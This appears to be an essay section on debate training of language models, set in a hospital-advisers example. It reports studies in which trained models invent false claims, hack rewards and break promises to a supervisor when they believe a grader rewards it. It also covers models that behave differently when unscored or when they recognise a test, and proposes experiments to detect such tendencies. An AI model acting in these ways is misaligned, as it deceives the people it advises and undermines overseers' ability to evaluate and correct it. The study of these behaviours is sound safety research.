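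The persuasive skill transferred to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). False claims increased in five of the six cases above, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. So habits that win over an audience can persist after the rewards stop, despite instructions to avoid them. However, the main tests used new items from the same three tasks, so they don't show whether the models also became less truthful on other tasks.

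None of the competing messages could include criticism of the other. The same limitation hurt Kenton and colleagues' contest between two solutions. In the doctor's case, A's advocate could point out that B's advocate had invented a detail, and training against such an opponent might have prevented the habit of inventing details.

Reward hacking may spread further than this. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that models trained in the company's own environments, after learning to hack rewards there, also misbehaved in unrelated ways. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, also found some spread. But a commenter on the follow-up noted that the rates of misbehaviour were low on every test but one and that the error bars were fairly wide. The commenter added that a prompt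 openly asking the model to hack produced the most misbehaviour on average, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. If asking openly for a behaviour doesn't reliably contain it, telling an advocate in its prompt to argue for B gives less protection than Marks and colleagues' account suggests. This evidence leaves the question open.

### Keeping the rewards going

One answer to the problem of rewards that stop is not to stop them. Buhl and colleagues build this into their safety case sketch, which is an outline of the argument a developer could make that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The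 company then resets the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game, meaning that it has reached something close to a global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

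They support the claim about mistakes by comparing debate with an imaginary, impractical procedure in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. A debate between strong players should reach the same verdict by following only one line of argument. The main threat is an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic effort. For instance, A's advocate might cite a combined analysis of 400 trials whose conclusion is false. The analysis must contain an error, but B's advocate can't work out which trial is at fault. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate, in which one player breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability, will make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

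Continued training is meant to keep the model from drifting once it is in use. A model that played well in training might meet new kinds of cases, or might have played well only because it was in training. So the company submits every action and answer to a debate on a question such as "is this answer true?" and retrains the model every k steps under the same reward as before. The final paper goes through n separate debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them. Nobody has to establish what goals the model has when it is unobserved, because the system "face[s] the same optimisation pressure towards truthfulness as during training".

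The approach works only where a few mistakes are tolerable. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from a single bad decision. With a perfect training objective, the average loss per decision over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to ρk/√T. If k is 100, this bound is about 0.1ρ after a million decisions and 0.01ρ after 100 million, ignoring the constant factor. Mistakes that the debate game permits add another ρε′ to the average, and further training does not remove that part.

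Besides the missing exploration guarantees, Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They also exclude questions that depend on values, and say that the claims about drift and tolerable errors fail where a few mistakes could do great harm. Overall, they conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Who would score the doctor's cases

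The hospital could try the same remedy and go on training its advisers on real consultations, but it would need a way to score each one. The easiest is to give a point to the advocate of whichever treatment the doctor prescribes. This would restore the fee in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, it is zero-sum, and nobody has to judge the truth. But in Beniers and colleagues' version of that model, advocates can't forge or hide evidence. Language models can do both, and El and Zou's results are a warning about training on an audience's choices. The advisers would also be learning from the person they are supposed to inform, so training would reward them for exploiting any weakness they found in her judgement.

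Patients' outcomes are harder to manipulate but carry little information. Suppose the better drug cures 60% of patients and the other cures 50%. If the doctor is 70% confident that drug A is better, prescribes it and the patient recovers, her confidence should rise only to about 74%. The hospital would need many cases to learn anything, and the results might take months to arrive.

A panel of specialists, or a model trained to imitate one, could review both advisers' arguments and the underlying files. This is the closest equivalent to Buhl and colleagues' judge. They argue that the judge's random mistakes should average out over training, so the errors that matter are systematic. If the panel tends to trust large trials too much, both advisers will learn to cite large trials. Repeated debates don't fix such a bias. If each debate independently has a 70% chance of catching a flawed argument,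 only about one flawed argument in 400 survives five debates, but a flaw that the panel never recognises survives all of them.

Continued training would help with evidence that is unfamiliar but easy to understand. In the earlier example of the regulator's safety notice, the panel would tend to side with the advocate whenever it showed the table, and each update would make the advocate more likely to show it again. The panel never has to notice an omission itself, because one of the two advocates always gains by presenting the omitted evidence.

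Continued training doesn't help in this way when the panel can't follow the evidence. If the damaging fact about A is a subtle error in how a trial handled patients who dropped out, an adviser who explains it uses up time without gaining any reward, so continued training would make both advisers less likely to mention it. A misleading case made entirely of true statements poses a similar problem, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that questions like "are there untrue claims in this paper?" may not catch one.

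The delay between updates also harms patients, and a hospital can't undo a prescription as easily as a company can discard a flawed research paper. If the hospital retrains after every 500 consultations, and a new kind of evidence cuts the disclosure rate from 1 to 0.25, the doctor's accuracy falls from 82.6% to about 73%. About 47 more patients would get the wrong drug before the first correction.

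Continued scoring is most useful if the model is a reward-seeker, because the model is then right to suspect that someone may be grading it. The hospital needn't score every conversation. If it scores one in 20 and the model can't tell which, the model still has a reason, though a weaker one, to oppose its counterpart in all of them. If the model can tell, it has a reason to do so only in the scored conversations, and the hospital's records would show better advice than most patients got.

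## Tests that could tell a wish to win from its substitutes

No published study appears to have measured whether a debate-trained model still prefers its assigned side to win once training is over. The training experiments of Kenton et al. and Arnesen et al. stayed inside the debate game. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closest to looking outside it. It studied models that became excessively competitive when a prompt placed them in a zero-sum debate. After the debate, it told each model whether it had won, reminded it of the stakes (the loser is "removed from the platform"), and gave it a questionnaire. Winners tended to credit their own performance and take responsibility for competing too hard, while losers more often blamed competitive tactics and the rules. People often talk this way after a contest, so the models may have been imitating them. The questions were also about the debate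 that had just ended.

The six tests below are therefore proposals. In each, a debate-trained model advises the doctor on drug B in a situation where winning requires different behaviour from persuading, pleasing, helping or scoring points. The drugs and trial reports should be fictional so that the model can't rely on what it knows about real ones.

### What to compare the model with

A debate-trained model might show the doctor every damaging report on A, but so might an assistant that had never debated. The tests therefore need two controls, both using the model as it was before debate training. One gets the same neutral prompt as the trained model, and the other gets a prompt telling it to fight for B. If the trained model opposes A's advocate more than the first control does, training changed something. But if the second control opposes the advocate just as much, the trained model may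 only be playing a role it could have played before training.

A lone persuader, like the one Arnesen and colleagues trained, would make a useful third control.

The trained model may also ignore the test's instructions, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it kept attacking even when prompted to be honest. The experimenter should end each test by asking the model to restate the rules, to tell disobedience from misunderstanding.

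### Six tests

**The doctor states a leaning.** B's advocate holds a report that damages A, and the doctor can look up the report. She says that she leans towards A, says that she leans towards B, or says nothing, and the experimenter measures q, the rate at which the advocate shows the report. If the advocate wants B to win, q should be highest when she leans towards A, because that is when the report can change her decision. If the advocate wants to please her, q should be lowest then. The advocate should also hold a report that damages B. A helpful adviser would show both reports, while one that wants B to win would show only the first.

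Carro and colleagues used a similar design in which the judge's leaning existed only in the debaters' prompts, so it couldn't affect the verdict directly. They also found that when debaters took turns, judges favoured whichever spoke second, so a test with two advocates should vary the speaking order.

**The plainer argument wins.** The experimenter asks B's advocate to submit one of two finished texts, either an elegant essay on B's strengths or a clumsy table row showing more hospital admissions on A. The advocate also sees the doctor's last ten decisions, all of which were based on admissions. An advocate that wants B prescribed should send the row, and one that has only learned to write well should send the essay. If the doctor says she enjoys good writing, an advocate that wants to please her should send the essay too. Like the advocate that wants B prescribed, a helpful adviser would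 send the row, so the test needs a second version in which the row is true but misleading, perhaps because the patients were much younger than hers.

In one test, a statistical program reanalyses a single trial, and a doctor prescribes whichever drug the program favours. Each advocate nominates a trial for the program and writes a memo. The doctor reads the memos and comments on them, but her opinion has no effect on the choice of drug. If drug B's advocate wants B to win, it should put its effort into finding the trial most likely to favour B. If it wants to persuade or please the doctor, it should work on the memo, and if it wants to be a helpful adviser, it should nominate the most reliable trial.

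**The advocate changes sides.** Halfway through, the experimenter tells B's advocate that it now represents A. If it wants its assigned side to win, it should attack its own earlier case and reveal the evidence it had been withholding. If it wants to please the doctor, it would be slow to switch if she had already begun to favor B.

The test would reveal more if the advocate knew from the start that it would switch from B to A before the doctor decides. If it then held back its best evidence for B in the first half, it would be planning for the final verdict. It could not have learned this as a habit from ordinary debate training, where advocates never switch sides mid-debate. If it showed the evidence, the result would be ambiguous, because it might want whichever side it currently represents to do well.

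**The experimenter can offer the two copies a deal.** Suppose B's advocate holds the damaging report and would win 80% of the time by using it. The experimenter offers both advocates a draw, in which neither shows anything damaging and the doctor sends the patient to a specialist. An advocate that wants to win should refuse when it holds strong evidence and accept when it holds none. A persuader's answer should depend little on its evidence. The experimenter then offers each advocate 0.9 points for staying silent. A reward-seeker should accept, since fighting would earn it only 0.8 points on average, while an advocate that wants B prescribed should still refuse.

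This test needs a comparison with the model before debate training, because models differ greatly in how readily they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed greatly between model generations from the same developer. A debate-trained model that refuses 90% of deals might have refused just as many before training.

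**Nobody is grading.** The experimenter convinces the advocate that no one will score the conversation or train on it, then compares q with its value in a scored debate. A reward-seeker may stop opposing A's advocate, while a model with any of the other goals should behave as before.

| Test | Wish to win | Persuasiveness | Judge-pleasing | Ordinary helpfulness | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
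| Doctor states a leaning | q highest when she leans against its side | q unrelated to her leaning | q lowest when she leans against its side | Shows evidence for and against its side | Follows the scorer it imagines |
| Plainer argument wins | Sends the plain text | Sends the polished text | Sends what she says she likes | Sends what informs her best | Plain text, if the verdict sets its score |
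| Outside check decides | Picks the trial that favours its side | Works on the memo | Writes the memo to her taste | Picks the most reliable trial | Works on whatever sets its score |
| Sides swap | Attacks its own earlier case | Writes a fluent new case | Stays close to her current view | Explains both sides | Like a wish to win, if the verdict sets its score |
| Deal offered | Refuses when its evidence is strong, whatever the points | Answer unrelated to its evidence | Accepts if she seems to want agreement | Accepts only if the patient loses nothing | Accepts if the deal pays more |
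| Nobody is grading | q unchanged | q unchanged | q still follows her leaning | q unchanged | q may fall |

The table omits the case of an assistant playing a part because, while its prompt tells it to advocate, it would behave much like an advocate that wants to win. Only the controls can distinguish the two. A model that plays well purely by habit should match the first column on familiar tasks but differ from it when the format is new, as in the deals and the announced swap.

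### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to tell an advocate that discloses 90% of the time from one that discloses 60% of the time. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.6, and p̄ is their average, 0.75. The formula gives 31.5, so each group needs about 32 cases. Running all six tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 26%, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to 49 cases per group.

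Smaller differences take many more cases to detect. Telling a rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8, which is close to the doctor's threshold for skipping a referral, takes about 199 cases per group.

The 32 cases have to be different, because answers to the same question tend to agree. With four answers to each of eight questions and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 32 answers would carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

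### Making the model believe that nobody is grading

The last test depends on the advocate believing what the experimenter tells it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has proposed a related experiment, which he calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and observe whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do so, even if it understands that the developers may then not deploy it.

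An honest test could be adapted to look for a wish to win by putting two controls in the container, one that sets the advocate's score and one that records the decision in favour of its side. A reward-seeker would use the first and an advocate that wants to win would use the second, while a helpful assistant might use neither. The experimenter would have to carry out the recorded decision for the offer to be honest, so it should be about something trivial, such as which of two brands of paper an office buys.

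Mallen thinks the model may well not trust the offer, since the developers could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved and train against what it did. They could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to believe them, but he isn't confident that either would work. Training against the test results would be worse, because the model might learn to distrust honest tests, or the training might replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which would pass an honest test to stay in use.

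Another approach changes what the model believes instead of telling it anything. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each in the direction its documents attribute to the grader, the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader. The documents never describe how models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

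Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish without it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues usually express such gaps in log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

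For the doctor's advisers, one copy's documents could state that graders reward advocates whose drug gets prescribed, while doctors want balanced advice. The other copy's documents would state that graders reward balance, while doctors want each adviser to argue hard for its own drug. The experimenter would then measure how often each copy discloses evidence against its own drug. If the model seeks reward, the second copy should disclose more. If it follows the doctor's wishes, the first copy should disclose more. If it wants to win, both copies should hide the evidence.

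This method has mostly worked on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership, and the method usually identified which one a model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a large increase in reward-seeking in a model that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on programming tests.

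A null result would be hard to interpret, however. The models didn't always recall the implanted beliefs during a task, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. Their tasks were also mostly short programming problems. Training on the documents could change an advocate in other ways, perhaps weakening the habits it learned from debate.

### Measures of goal-directedness

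*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly a system pursues any given goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal with some degree of skill than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.19, where 0 means that it chooses at random and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that it always goes towards the cheese.

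The same calculation works for B's advocate. Suppose it receives a report that is equally likely to help or hurt B and must choose whether to show it. If it shows helpful reports and hides harmful ones 90% of the time, it scores 0.37 for the goal of getting B prescribed.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only in a small grid world, and they point out several limits. The score depends on which outcome the experimenter chooses. If the outcome were the model's own text, a language model could always look perfectly goal-directed, so the outcome has to be the doctor's prescription. In their experiment, the score also fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence of trying. If B is winning anyway, the advocate's behaviour is weak evidence of its goal. The measure also can't separate a real goal from one that coincides with it in the cases tested.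 Separating them requires changing the situation, as the six tests do.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability. They gave eight models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. They also tested each part of the task alone, and used the results to calculate how well each model would do if it used all of its ability. Goal-directedness is then:

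(actual score − score from random choices) / (score at full ability − score from random choices)

Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most models were not fully goal-directed.

The formula suits the test in which the plainer argument wins. Suppose choosing between the two texts at random would win half the time, and the advocate, when asked separately, correctly predicts the winning text 85% of the time. If the texts it submits win 60% of the time, its goal-directedness is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. The advocate can usually identify the winning text but submits it only slightly more often than chance, which counts against a wish to win. Without the separate question, the experimenter couldn't rule out that the advocate was bad at predicting which text would win.

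Everitt and colleagues' measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt, and they explicitly exclude "intrinsic or fine-tuned ones". An experimenter looking for a learned wish to win would have to leave winning out of the prompt. They also found that models ranked in roughly the same order across different tasks, which suggests that diligence is a general trait. Debate training might make a model more diligent at everything, so the experimenter should also give it the block tasks before and after training. If it improves as much on those as on the debate tests, the debate tests alone are poor evidence of a wish to win.

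*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests in a grid world with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that aren't. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. If a debate-trained model had an internal representation of its side winning, researchers could suppress it and see whether the model still disclosed the report. But the goal in a grid world is a particular square, and it is much less clear what to look for in an advocate.

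### Recognised tests and rival explanations

A model that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the tester wants. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users while pursuing the grader's approval. An advocate could also show the doctor the report because it suspected an experiment on disclosure. Reading its reasoning would help only partly, since Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the model never mentioned grading.

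Even without this problem, any finite set of choices fits more than one goal. Xu and Rivera (2024) allow for this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, where goal-directedness depends on whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many simple reward functions. In Affonso's games, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the final round, when defecting could no longer be punished. They may value cooperation for its own sake, or they may not reason backwards from the end of the game, and Affonso's design can't distinguish these explanations.

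An advocate that passed all six tests might want its side to win in every conversation, or only in conversations with a rival adviser. These two goals predict the same choices wherever a rival is present, so 3,200 cases with rivals would separate them no better than 32. The doctor always consults both advisers, so the difference is harmless to her, but it would matter if she stopped consulting one and asked the other for a final opinion. The hospital should therefore choose test cases that resemble the ways she will use the advisers, and withhold some from the developer so that no one can train the model to pass them.
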